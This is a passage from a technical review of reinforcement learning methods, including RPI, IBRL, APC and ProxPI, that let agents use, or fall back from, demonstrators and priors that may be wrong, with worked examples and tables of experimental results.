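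In a task like the grid world, zero can also be a poor neutral prediction because it is much too optimistic. An adviser that predicted the average return in every state would also give no state a higher value than another, and it would be harder for a wrong adviser to beat. By Wiewiora's result, a constant potential only shifts all the starting Q-values by the same amount, but Müller and Kudenko's experiment shows that this can change how fast the agent learns.

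### Demonstrators with different goals

Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2021), in *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators*, later turned from value estimates to recordings by several demonstrators whose goals may have differed. Their method compares rewards instead of returns. A neural network learns from each set of recordings which features of a situation the demonstrator's task rewarded, and it does the same for the agent's own task. Comparing rewards avoids judging an adviser by how well a beginner performs. Rewards are also steadier than values, since a constant error of 0.1 in the reward becomes an error of 10 in the value when γ = 0.99.

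Each task's reward then corresponds to a list of numbers, μ. The agent chooses the weights aᵢ that minimise

‖μ_target − Σ aᵢμᵢ‖² + Σ aᵢ² × (uncertainty about demonstrator i)

with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The second term discourages the agent from relying on a single demonstrator. At each training step, the agent either learns from its own experience or picks a demonstrator according to these weights and learns from a batch of that demonstrator's recordings. The share of training on recordings falls over time.

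One test used a simulated supply chain with a factory, six warehouses and unknown delivery costs. The demonstrations came from three scenarios that differed in which routes were expensive. When the true costs matched one scenario, the agent did about as well as one that used only the best demonstrator. In another test, the true costs matched none of the three. The agent gave roughly equal weight to the first two scenarios, each of which partly resembled the true costs, and earned substantially more than agents that used only the second or only the third. The results are averages over five runs.

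So a mixture can work when no demonstrator has the right goal, provided that some of them are partly right. But the weights must add up to 1 even if every demonstrator is badly wrong. Suppose a single number describes each goal, the agent's is 1, and the two demonstrators' are −1 and −2. If we ignore uncertainty, the agent puts all its weight on −1, although a neutral goal of 0 would be closer. It then trains on recordings whose rewards point the wrong way. The schedule protects the agent by phasing out the recordings, at the same pace whether they help or not. If the weights could add up to less than 1, the agent could reject every demonstrator.

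## Counting the learner among its own advisers

One way to let an agent reject every adviser is to count the learner as an adviser too, so that it can follow its own policy wherever that does better than all the others. PRQ-Learning made this choice once per episode. Later methods make it in every state, and they judge an adviser by the reward it earns on the new task rather than by its own predictions.

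### The best adviser in each state

The groundwork came from Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*. Their method, MAMBA, doesn't yet include the learner. Each adviser k is a policy, and Vᵏ(s) is the expected return from following it from state s to the end of the episode. The baseline is the highest of these values:

f_max(s) = max over k of Vᵏ(s)

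An agent could follow whichever adviser has the highest value in its current state. Cheng and colleagues prove that this does at least as well as any single adviser, and switching can do much better. In one of their examples, an adviser that always goes left and one that always goes right each earn 1/2, while an agent that switches between them twice earns 1. But if one adviser is best in every state, the agent copies it and does no better.

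MAMBA therefore looks one step ahead. It favours the action with the largest advantage,

A(s, a) = r + E[f_max(s′)] − f_max(s)

where E is the average over possible next states. This is the best action if the best adviser takes over immediately afterwards. When one adviser is best everywhere, looking ahead is at least as good as following it and usually better. In other cases either rule can win. In another example, the agent that follows the best adviser reaches the best outcome, while the agent that looks ahead settles for 0.75. The baseline assumes that a single adviser will finish the episode, so it undervalues states where switching again would pay off.

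MAMBA has to estimate all these values. In each round, the learner acts until a random moment, and then a randomly chosen adviser finishes the episode. MAMBA uses the return to train its value estimate for that adviser. The learner then plays a full episode alone and updates its policy from that episode, so it never needs to see which actions the advisers took.

### When every adviser is poor

Suppose again that the goal is ten steps to the right and that every adviser always steps left. Every adviser's value is zero, so f_max is zero everywhere. Stepping right has a positive advantage next to the goal, where it earns the reward at once. One step further back, stepping right leads to a state where every adviser would step left, so its advantage is zero. An agent that looks just one step ahead therefore learns only the last step, however long it trains.

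The advantage has the same form as a shaped reward with f_max as the potential. MAMBA adds up the advantages of successive steps, and a parameter λ controls how far ahead it looks:

A(now) + λA(one step later) + λ²A(two steps later) + …

The agent does ordinary reinforcement learning at λ = 1, where the potentials cancel, and looks one step ahead at λ = 0. Cheng and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.9. If f_max is zero everywhere, this amounts to learning alone with a discount factor of 0.9. That is better than learning only the last step, but a reward 100 steps away counts for only about 0.003% of its value.

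On four simulated control tasks, MAMBA did much better than both learning from scratch and imitating the best adviser. The advisers were weak but not useless. In CartPole, the best scored 87 and the worst 9. Cheng and colleagues say the advisers must show some meaningful behaviour and can't act completely at random.

### Adding the learner to the set

Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, add the current learner to the set. Their method is called Robust Policy Improvement (RPI), and its baseline and advantage are

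f⁺(s) = max[V¹(s), …, Vᴷ(s), V_learner(s)]

A⁺(s, a) = r + E[f⁺(s′)] − f⁺(s)

The max⁺-following policy follows the member with the highest value in each state, and the max⁺-aggregation policy takes the action with the largest A⁺. RPI builds on max⁺-aggregation. If the learner has the highest value in every state, max⁺-following just follows the learner, so it brings no improvement. Max⁺-aggregation can still improve the learner, because f⁺ is then the learner's own value and A⁺ is the ordinary advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. In this case, RPI becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

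In the ten-step example, a learner that has mastered the last step has a value of 1 in the cell next to the goal. Stepping right from one cell further back then has an advantage of 1, so the learner can master that step too, and then the one before it. But it must first reach the goal by exploring, and bad advisers don't help with that.

Now take a state where two advisers have values of 0.3 and 0.5, while the learner improves from 0.2 to 0.6:

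| Learner's value | Baseline in MAMBA | Baseline in RPI | Whose value RPI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Second adviser |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Second adviser |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Learner |

Suppose that, one step earlier, the agent can either enter this state or take a reward of 0.55 and stop. Once its own policy has a value of 0.6 in this state, it should enter. An agent that looks one step ahead with MAMBA's baseline stops, because it compares 0.5 with 0.55. With RPI's baseline, it compares 0.6 with 0.55 and enters.

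The adviser's value helps earlier on. Suppose the alternative is a reward of 0.3. A learner that relied on its own value of 0.2 would stop, but with a baseline of 0.5 it enters. It loses some reward at first because it can't yet do what the adviser does, but it gets the practice it needs to catch up.

### Choosing whom to follow

Testing advisers at random, as MAMBA does, wastes episodes on bad ones. In *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023) proposed a method called MAPS that chooses advisers more selectively. It trains several networks to predict each adviser's value and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The adviser with the highest sum of mean prediction and standard deviation then finishes the episode. An adviser can therefore be chosen because it looks good or because the agent knows little about it.

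With K advisers and episodes of H steps, the number of visits MAPS needs to find the best adviser in a state grows roughly as K + H² log K, compared with KH² log K for random testing. MAPS beat MAMBA and the best adviser, as well as learning from scratch, on three of four control tasks. It still cannot choose the learner as an adviser.

RPI adds the learner to the set of advisers but scores it more cautiously. An adviser's score is its mean estimate plus one standard deviation, while the learner's is its mean estimate minus one. If the second adviser's mean is 0.5 and the learner's is 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, the adviser scores 0.6 and the learner 0.5. The adviser then finishes the episode, which gives the agent more data about that adviser. If both standard deviations fall to 0.04 and the means stay the same, the adviser scores 0.54 and the learner 0.56, so the learner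 finishes the episode.

That rule only decides who collects data. For the policy update, RPI uses the value estimate with the highest mean among the members, unless that estimate is too uncertain, meaning its standard deviation is above a threshold, usually 0.5. In that case, RPI falls back on the learner's own value estimate.

### How RPI performed

Liu and colleagues tested RPI on four simulated control problems, such as running and swinging up a pole, and four simulated robot-arm tasks, such as closing a window. The advisers for each task were three policies saved at different points in training. They compared RPI with MAMBA, MAPS, pure imitation, imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and PPO, which learned from scratch. PPO had slightly fewer interactions because it had no advisers to evaluate before training.

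RPI did best on all eight tasks in the main comparison, but not on the button-pressing task in additional runs with frequent rewards. On CartPole it reached a return of 645 with three advisers but less than 600 with any one of them, so it combined their strengths. Taking uncertainty into account when choosing which policy finishes the episode raised the total return over four tasks from 1,014 to 1,418. Nearly 80% of that gain came from CartPole, and almost none came from Pendulum.

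The most relevant runs used poor advisers and gave a reward only on success. In the window-closing task, RPI did better than MAMBA, MAPS and PPO. In the faucet-opening task, Liu and colleagues report that RPI beat MAMBA and MAPS but don't report that it beat PPO. The window result is good evidence that the fallback works, but the faucet result leaves open whether the agent would have done better alone.

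With no advisers, RPI performed about as well as PPO on Pendulum, which confirms that the algorithm reduces to its from-scratch baseline. A set of bad advisers is a harder test, because the agent has to evaluate them before it can dismiss them. An adviser trained for the opposite goal would be harder still, but RPI should handle one fairly well because it would measure the adviser's poor returns on the actual task.

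### Comparing two actions

Policy expansion, from Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, needs no separate value estimate for each adviser. It freezes a policy learned from recordings and adds a new one that continues to learn. Both propose an action in every state, and a single critic scores the proposals. The agent then chooses action aᵢ with probability

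P(i) = exp(Q(s, aᵢ)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, aⱼ)/α)

RPI estimates what would happen if an adviser finished the episode. This rule checks only whether the adviser's next action is worth taking, so the agent can accept one suggestion and ignore the next.

On a standard set of simulated tasks, policy expansion performed best overall among the methods tested. The agent that learned from scratch performed worst and learned nothing useful in mazes with sparse rewards. The frozen policy was trained on data for the same tasks, so these results are better evidence that good guidance helps than that bad guidance does no harm.

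Choosing between the two proposals at every step is a weakness when the guidance is bad. A critic that has not yet been trained on any rewards may give both proposals about the same value, so the agent in effect chooses at random. In the ten-step example, choosing at random at every step did far more harm than doing so once per attempt. RPI avoids this because its learner also plays full episodes alone. Policy expansion starts with a critic trained on the recordings, and performance dropped sharply when Zhang and colleagues removed that critic. But if the rewards in the recordings had been for a different goal, the critic would initially have favoured the wrong policy.

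IBRL, by contrast, always takes the proposal with the higher value. Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, use the same comparison when they train the critic:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max[Q(s′, adviser's action), Q(s′, learner's action)]

The critic learns how much reward the agent could get by continuing to choose between the learner's and the adviser's proposed actions, so it can give a state a high value before the learner has learned how to act there. Removing this choice from the critic's training slowed learning more than removing the adviser's proposals from exploration.

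Hu and colleagues point out how the rule can get stuck. In the earlier state with actions worth 0.2 and 1.0, suppose the adviser proposes the action worth 0.2 and the learner proposes the one worth 1.0, whose estimated value is still 0. The agent always takes the adviser's action, so it never discovers that its own is better. They instead choose by softmax, as policy expansion does, so that the agent sometimes tries its own action. This version worked better when the agent observed numerical states. With camera images the simpler rule was good enough, perhaps because updating a large network for one action also changes its estimates for others.

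On a real robot arm, IBRL picked up a block 95% of the time from positions where the copied policy always failed. It hung a cloth on a hook 85% of the time, compared with 65% for the copied policy and at most 35% for two other methods that used the demonstrations. The copied policy, acting as adviser, was useless from some starting positions but good from others, and the agent could learn from those successes.

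### Weaker advisers for a team

*Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) extends IBRL to teams of two or three simulated agents. The critics choose between the adviser's action and the learner's separately for each agent. The demonstrators for two of the tasks usually failed, succeeding 37% of the time in Balance, where three agents lift a package on a beam, and 28% in Transport, where they push a package to a goal.

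| Task | Learning without demonstrations | Copied policy | Demonstrator | Extended IBRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, return | −43.9 | −48.7 | −17.9 | −20.9 |
| Buzzwire, return | −194.6 | −137.5 | −71.2 | −68.9 |
| Balance, success rate | 0.1% | 29% | 37% | 42% |
| Transport, return | −0.05 | 15.7 | 37.2 | 21.3 |

An adviser that fails most of the time can still be very useful if learning alone never finds a reward. On Navigation, where exploration alone made progress, the advantage was smaller, and a method that only replayed the demonstrations did slightly better in the end. On Transport, the adviser was often right for one agent and wrong for another. When the critics had to choose one policy for the whole team, the final return was 15.3, about the same as the copied policy's.

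The experiments also showed that a learner can remain dependent on its adviser because it has not mastered the parts of the task that the adviser handles. On Buzzwire, two agents carry a ball through a narrow corridor. With the original IBRL objective, the team scored −81.6 when the critics could still choose the adviser's actions, but −111.6 when the learner acted alone. The extended method closed this gap by adding an imitation penalty wherever the critics rate the adviser's action higher, much like a gradual version of the Q-filter.

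### Errors in the value estimates

All these methods compare estimates, and taking the highest one favours whichever happens to be too high. Suppose the learner's true value in some state is 0.5 and every adviser's is 0.2, and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The chance that some adviser looks better than the learner is then:

| Number of advisers | Typical error of 0.1 | Typical error of 0.3 |
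|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 24% |
| 3 | 4% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 68% |

Adding bad advisers makes a mistake more likely, even if the estimates stay equally accurate. In practice the estimates also get worse, because each adviser needs its own data. Cheng and colleagues found that extra advisers helped less on their larger tasks and gave this as the reason. In their theory, more training reduces the effect of random noise in the updates but not the effect of systematic errors in the value estimates.

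If an agent overrates an adviser, the adviser acts more often, and its poor returns lower the agent's estimate of it. But those returns come only from the states the adviser visits. On a running task, RPI learned better from a mediocre adviser than from a nearly optimal one. Liu and colleagues explain that the better adviser rarely reached bad states, so the agent had little data for predicting how that adviser would do from the states a beginner reaches. MAPS may have done poorly on its fourth task, walking, for the same reason. Errors can also favour the learner over a useful adviser, as Shen and Sloth found with IBRL.

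The clearest evidence comes from varying RPI's uncertainty threshold. At a threshold of 0, the agent always uses its own value because the networks' estimates never match exactly. The advisers then have effectively no influence on the policy update, so the first column below roughly approximates learning from scratch. Higher thresholds let in less reliable estimates.

| Task | Threshold 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
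|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 253 | 291 | 53 | 81 |
| Walker | 329 | 402 | 32 | 38 |
| CartPole | 446 | 670 | 302 | 303 |
| Pendulum | 34 | 38 | 54 | 52 |

On the first three tasks, accepting unreliable estimates was much worse than leaving the advisers out, even though the learner was still in the set. Accepting them helped on Pendulum, where the reward was sparse. The learner's own values are of little use until it has found the reward, so even an unreliable estimate can be an improvement. The best threshold therefore depends on the task, and Liu and colleagues recommend tuning it.

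## Keeping one component of the agent free of any prior

An agent that treats its own policy as one of its advisers can reject all the others, but this helps only if that policy is free of the bad guidance. In many designs it isn't, because the policy starts out imitating the demonstrations or acts through a network trained on them. Rietz and colleagues' Adaptive Policy Composition (APC) keeps one component of the agent free of any prior. It builds on PARROT, an earlier method that could in theory undo its prior without such a component.

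### Learning which noise to use

Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *PARROT*, trained a neural network to turn random noise into actions like those in demonstrations. The network takes the current state s and a list of random numbers z, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outputs an action a = f(z; s). Training makes the demonstrated actions likely outputs. The network then stays fixed while the agent learns which z to choose in each state. To the agent, the network is part of the environment. Even a random z gives a sensible movement.

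The network is a normalising flow, a chain of simple steps that can all run backwards. Each step splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with

y₂ = x₂ × exp(v(x₁, s)) + q(x₁, s)

Here v and q are learned functions. The output still contains x₁, so one can easily recompute v and q and solve for x₂. Every action therefore comes from exactly one z, and Singh and colleagues argue that the agent "retains full control" over what it does. No action has zero probability, so the support problem doesn't arise.

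An action can still be very hard to reach. Suppose the demonstrated actions in some state centre on 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the flow has learned a = 0.8 + 0.1z. If the new task needs an action of 0, the agent must output z = −8. It initially samples z from a standard normal distribution, which gives −8 or less about six times in 10¹⁶ draws. The agent could learn to output −8 if rewards guided it there step by step, but a sparse reward doesn't provide that guidance.

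Singh and colleagues tested PARROT on a simulated robot arm, with camera images as the only observations and a reward of +1 for success. The prior came from 50,000 short recordings of the arm picking up and moving objects. PARROT learned all the test tasks, which involved new objects, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, made no progress on any of them when trained from scratch.

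Singh and colleagues also trained priors on the wrong kind of task. A prior trained on pick-and-place recordings still worked well for grasping. With a prior trained only on grasping, the agent scored close to zero on pick-and-place, probably because the arm has to open its gripper to put an object down and the recordings never included that. SAC also scored zero on tasks like these, so the wrong prior did no measurable harm there. But the agent didn't overcome the prior either, and the researchers concede that actions missing from the training data can become very unlikely.

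*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this idea to diffusion policies, which turn noise into an action through several rounds of refinement. On a real robot arm, a policy trained on ten demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 attempts. After an agent spent about 40 episodes learning which noise to feed the policy, the arm succeeded in 9 of 10. RLPD, which put the same demonstrations in its replay buffer, never succeeded.

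A diffusion policy trained in the usual way outputs only actions like those in its data, whatever noise it receives. This helps when the data contain the right actions, but otherwise it keeps the agent from finding them. *OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in steering the noise, which works fast if the pretrained policy already covers good actions, but the agent struggles to find new behaviour. The paper's method instead updates the whole policy, and reportedly can bring policies that copy demonstrations poorly close to full success.

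### One actor per prior, and one without

Rietz and colleagues found that agents using PARROT could rarely escape a mismatched prior in practice. APC keeps PARROT's flows but adds a way around them:

1. For each set of demonstrations, APC trains a flow and then freezes it. The recordings need only states and actions, without rewards.
2. Each flow gets its own actor, a SAC agent that learns which z to output. One further actor has no flow. It chooses actions directly and learns from scratch.
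3. In every state, each actor proposes an output and its own critic estimates the value. A selector then picks one actor at random, favouring those with higher values.
4. The chosen actor's action goes to the environment, which returns a reward and the next state.
5. APC runs the other flows backwards to find the z that would have produced the same action. It adds the step to every actor's replay buffer, and all of them learn from it.

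PRQ-Learning used a softmax to choose one policy for a whole episode. The selector in APC uses one in every state:

P(actor i) = exp(Vᵢ(s)/η) / Σ exp(Vⱼ(s)/η)

The temperature η controls how much the values matter. Suppose an actor with a prior has a value of 7, while the prior-free actor improves from 5 to 9:

| Value of the prior-free actor | Value of the actor with a prior | Chance of picking the prior-free actor, η = 1 | Same, η = 100 |
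|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 12% | 49.5% |
| 9 | 7 | 88% | 50.5% |

At a temperature of 1, the agent mostly follows the prior at first and mostly ignores it later. At 100, it always chooses at random whether to follow the prior, so a bad prior still determines about half of the actions no matter how much the critics have learned.

Whether a temperature is high depends on the size of the rewards. In a maze that Rietz and colleagues used, each step carries a penalty of up to 1, and with γ = 0.99 an actor that never reaches the goal has a value of about −100. One that reaches it in 30 steps has a value of about −26. At a temperature of 10 the selector would almost never pick the worse actor, but at 100 it would do so about a third of the time. Of the five temperatures they tried in this maze, from 0.01 to 100, only 100 caused trouble, when the prior was mismatched.

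The fifth step of the method relies on the flows being invertible. If the prior-free actor takes an action of 0, APC records it as z = −8 for the flow a = 0.8 + 0.1z and as z = 2 for the flow a = −0.5 + 0.25z. Each actor's record pairs the same reward with its own version of the action. When an actor with a good prior reaches the goal, the prior-free actor also gets a record of how to do it in ordinary actions.

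Learning from other actors' choices can be slow and unstable. Singh and colleagues tried a version of PARROT in which the prior chose 90% of the actions and an ordinary SAC agent learned from the results. This agent learned more slowly than PARROT and was unstable on some tasks, perhaps because the actions in the data differed so much from those it would have chosen. In APC, the prior-free actor also collects its own data, and it collects more as its value rises.

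APC lets the actors with priors keep learning, so a roughly suitable prior can become a good policy, whereas Zhang and colleagues' policy expansion keeps the old policy frozen. The drawback is the added computation. Every actor is a complete SAC learner with its own critic, so ten priors require eleven learners running in parallel.

### Mazes, kitchens and a racing track

The first tests used a maze in which a point has to travel from the centre to one of four goals. For each goal, Rietz and colleagues recorded 100 episodes from a fully trained agent. They then gave recordings for the wrong goal to a learner and trained it for up to 1.5 million steps, with three random seeds. PARROT ended with a success rate of 0%, SAC combined with an imitation loss reached 7%, and APC reached 100%. Small differences would mean little with only three seeds, but APC led by at least 93 percentage points.

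APC also reached 100% sooner than SAC did from scratch, even though its prior was for another goal. A plausible reason is that a policy for any goal at least heads out of the centre, while an untrained agent jitters around its starting point.

With demonstrations of the right goal, PARROT was fastest, since random noise passed through its prior nearly solved the task. APC was a little slower because its critics first had to learn which actor to use. It still beat SAC, the imitation method, and the Q-filter, which imitates only where the critic rates the demonstrated action above the agent's own.

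The second set of tests used a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has seven tasks, such as opening a microwave, moving a kettle or flipping a light switch. In each test, the learner had to open the microwave and was given recordings of just one task. When the recordings showed the wrong task, PARROT and the imitation method either learned much more slowly or failed, while APC solved the task every time. With the right recordings, the imitation method was slightly faster than APC.

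The kitchen environment normally gives a reward only on success. To save computing time, Rietz and colleagues instead gave a reward at every step, based on how close the gripper was to the object and how close the object was to its final position, plus a bonus of 100 at the end. This made learning from scratch feasible on the microwave task, and the prior-free actor benefited as much as SAC did.

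The hinge cabinet's door is harder to open, and no method opened it without recordings of that task. APC also failed without them because its prior-free actor is only as good as learning from scratch. The runs on tasks other than the microwave used two seeds.

In the third test, the demonstrations were for the right task but not very good. A person drove ten laps of a simulated racing track, averaging a return of about 250 when the best drivers reach about 900. The learners compared as follows, averaged over three seeds:

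| Learner | What happened |
|---|---|
| SAC from scratch | Best return after about 250,000 steps |
| PARROT | Barely better than the human driver |
| Imitation loss | Passed the human driver, but learned slowly |
| Q-filter | Best return after about 100,000 steps |
| APC | Best return after about 30,000 steps |

The human recordings contained about 30,000 steps. Including them doubles APC's total, which is still only about a quarter of what SAC needed. PARROT's result is the clearest sign that the flow limited performance here. Its agent could in principle have driven like the best agent, and the track gave frequent rewards to learn from, but its driving stayed close to that of the person it had learned from.

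### Overcommitting to what worked first

An agent can have a component free of any prior and still fail to use it. Rietz and colleagues tested this on the racing track by changing the selector, the sharing of experience, or both. To change the selector, they replaced the softmax with a separate network that learned which actor to choose. Only the complete method consistently reached the best return.

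The learned selector got stuck choosing the actor with the human prior. Early on, that actor drove much better than the untrained prior-free actor, so the selector learned to favour it, and the prior-free actor got little practice. The problem was worse when the actors didn't share experience, because each step by the favoured actor then improved only that actor. PRQ-Learning had a similar weakness when old policies earned a little reward before the new policy had earned any.

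Rietz and colleagues call this primacy bias. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) introduced the term to reinforcement learning in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using it to describe a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on that data, and then resumed normal training. The robot had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

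A second experiment tested whether the problem was the data or the network's ability to learn. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave all the data it had collected to a fresh agent with the same settings, which improved quickly. The data had been good enough, but the old network could no longer learn from them. To fix this, they periodically reset some or all of the network's weights and kept the replay buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks, the resets raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656.

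The two problems overlap but aren't identical. In the robot experiments, one network had lost its ability to learn, while on the racing track the prior-free actor mainly had too little experience to learn from. Sharing experience let that actor learn from every step, but it didn't fix the learned selector, which seems to have been stuck on its early choices. The softmax has no weights of its own, so its choice probabilities change as soon as the critics' estimates do.

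Resetting the network could also be a fallback for an agent with wrong guidance, since it removes behavior that the network learned from the guidance. It would not help if the demonstrations stayed in the replay buffer, because the network would learn the same behavior from them again.

### Adding wrong priors one at a time

In the most informative test of APC, Rietz and colleagues returned to the maze and gave the agent one, two, three or all four of the priors for the four goals. One series always included the prior for the current goal, while the other always left it out, so the agent had at most three priors, all wrong. Using five seeds, they measured how long the agent trained before it succeeded every time.

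When the right prior was in the set, APC did about as well as SAC or better. Each wrong prior slowed learning, because the critics start untrained and the selector keeps sending the agent towards other goals. With no right prior, the agent still learned the task, so the fallback worked, but some negative transfer made APC slightly worse than SAC from scratch.

The reward in this test was also more helpful than in the main maze experiments. The original reward at each step was

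exp(−distance to the goal) − 1

Ten units from the goal, moving one unit closer raises the exponential reward by less than 0.0001. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a sparse reward, and they replaced it with the negative distance, so that the same move raises the reward by 1. They explain that wrong priors do more damage when the reward is uninformative, because the critics can't learn which actors are misleading the agent. The denser reward made the effect of adding priors easier to study, but it also gave the selector the best chance of detecting bad ones.

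The earlier example, with a goal ten steps to the right, shows how quickly wrong priors could add up under a truly sparse reward. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every actor has the same value, so the selector picks among them evenly. Suppose the prior-free actor steps right half the time and each wrong prior does so 5% of the time:

| Wrong priors | Chance of a right step | Chance of success, new actor at every step | Chance of success, one actor per attempt |
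|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 1 | 0.275 | about 1 in 400,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 0.2 | about 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 3 | 0.1625 | about 1 in 78 million | about 1 in 4,000 |

APC chooses a new actor at every step, so it is in the third column. Sharing experience doesn't help at this stage, because no actor has succeeded yet. A selector that sometimes gave the prior-free actor a whole episode would limit the loss to a factor of about four, even with three wrong priors.

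This example is harsher than the maze, where a wrong prior may take the agent part of the way to the goal. In the maze, APC with a mismatched prior beat SAC under the original, nearly sparse reward but did slightly worse than SAC under the denser one. If wrong priors always did more damage under sparse rewards, one would expect the opposite.

Both results make sense if a wrong prior has two effects. It moves the agent around the maze, which helps when learning from scratch is slow, but it also pulls the agent towards the wrong place, which wastes time. A dense reward makes learning from scratch fast, so a wrong prior then mainly slows the agent down. Several wrong priors may slow the agent more than they help it, even under a sparse reward. Repeating the test with the original reward and a growing number of wrong priors would show whether this happens.

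### Is a set with no correct prior contrived?

Rietz and colleagues call the fully mismatched set "a contrived adversarial setting", which they included for completeness and consider very unlikely in practice. They concede that APC might never find the right behaviour if many badly wrong priors all led to irrelevant places and the reward came only on success. They argue that real priors are more likely to be partly right and that real rewards may be denser.

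Part of this is convincing. The four goals lie in different directions from the centre, and each prior is an expert at reaching only one of them. Household skills would have more in common with a new household task, if only because most of them involve reaching for something and gripping it. The loss was also small.

But a set without a correct prior is not unusual in itself. The main experiments in the same paper include many such sets. In one, a robot has to open a microwave using recordings of a kettle. Fernández and Veloso's office robot also had no correct prior whenever its owner sent it to a room unlike any it had learned to reach. An agent with a prior for the exact task hardly needs to learn, so people mostly want a learning agent for new tasks that no prior fits completely.

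Even without an adversary, several priors can share the same mistake if all their recordings come from one building, one robot or one demonstrator. In PARROT, for example, none of the grasping recordings showed the gripper opening to release an object. Splitting them into ten sets and training ten priors would not have added that action.

So the small loss in the maze seems a fair estimate of how much a few wrong priors hurt performance when the reward is informative. It is weak evidence about the case with many wrong priors and a sparse reward, where Rietz and colleagues expect trouble. Some risk may be unavoidable, since under certain conditions gaining from good data provably means risking harm from bad data.

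### Keeping a planner's samples free of the prior

The same design question comes up for robots that plan their movements. Im, Lim and Lee (2026), in *ProxPI*, compared several ways of combining a planner with a pretrained policy that doesn't fit the task. The planner has a simulator and a cost that measures how badly a movement turns out. It keeps a current plan, a sequence of commands for the next 20 to 40 steps, and repeats a short cycle:

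1. It makes between 32 and 128 random variations of a plan and simulates each one.
2. It gives each variation a weight of exp(−cost/λ), so that cheaper movements count for more.
3. The weighted average becomes the new plan. The robot carries out the first command, and the cycle starts again.

In a common scheme called a warm start, the pretrained policy proposes a plan, and the planner makes all its variations around that plan in every cycle. This saves computation if the policy is right, but if it is wrong, the planner improves the plan a little and then discards the improvement when it starts from the policy again.

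ProxPI makes its variations around the planner's own current plan and adds a penalty to the cost:

α × (distance from the policy's plan)²

This works much like a KL penalty. The policy influences the result but doesn't determine where the planner searches. Without the penalty, ProxPI is the ordinary planner, which serves as the from-scratch baseline.

Suppose a single number describes a plan, the best plan is 0 and the policy proposes 10. Near the best plan, the cost is half the squared distance from it, and with no penalty each cycle removes a tenth of the remaining distance. Using a formula that Im and colleagues derive for costs of this shape, and starting every planner at 10, gives:

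| Scheme | After 1 cycle | After 20 cycles | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 9.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Warm start | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| ProxPI, α = 0.05 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| ProxPI, α = 0.5 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

The warm start never gets past 9. These figures assume unlimited samples, so simulating more variations would not help the warm start. ProxPI gets close to the best plan with a light penalty, but only halfway there with a heavier one.

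Im and colleagues then ran 50 simulations of each scheme on five tasks. On the first three, a wheeled robot, a simple flat arm and a full robot arm met an obstacle that had been absent when their policies were trained. On the other two, a four-legged robot had to rear up and a humanoid had to squat, although their policies knew only how to walk. A score of 1 means that the robot reached the target and stayed there:

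| Scheme | Where the planner samples | Wheeled robot | Flat arm | Robot arm | Rearing | Squat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | Own plan | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.954 | 0.759 | 0.950 |
| Warm start | Policy's plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blend | Halfway between the two plans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Mixture | Half around each plan | 0.973 | 0.979 | 0.931 | 0.894 | 0.920 |
| GPC-CEM | Half from the policy | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.396 | 0.383 | 0.658 |
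| ProxPI | Own plan, with a penalty | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.953 | 0.895 | 0.952 |

Another scheme, Residual-MPPI, starts from the policy's plan and rewards agreement with the policy. It scored 0 on both tasks where Im and colleagues could run it. When the policies did suit the task, all the schemes scored between 0.985 and 0.994 on the two simplest robots, so before anything changed, the dangerous schemes looked as good as the others.

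Blend and the mixture use the policy about equally, but only the mixture recovered. Blending moves every sample away from the planner's own plan, while the mixture leaves half of the samples unchanged. Averaging a prior with something neutral therefore doesn't protect against a wrong prior as well as keeping part of the search free of it.

Samples free of the prior are not enough on their own either. GPC-CEM draws half its samples from the policy, as the mixture does, yet it did much worse on the three harder robots. It carries out the single best movement it finds instead of a weighted average, and it narrows its search around the best few. Im and colleagues suspect that this update caused the poor results, because another variant of the mixture also kept only the best samples and still did well.

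On the rearing task, ProxPI and the mixture both beat the planner without a prior, even though the walking policy could not rear up. As in the first maze test, a policy for the wrong task can still be useful when the baseline performs poorly. On the other four tasks, the planner scored at least 0.95 without a prior, so a prior could add little.

These planners also have an easier problem than APC. A planner can simulate a bad suggestion, compute its cost and reject it before the robot moves. An agent without a simulator has to carry out the suggestion to learn that it is bad, and with a sparse reward it may not learn this even then. The planner's cost, by contrast, always measures how far it is from the target.

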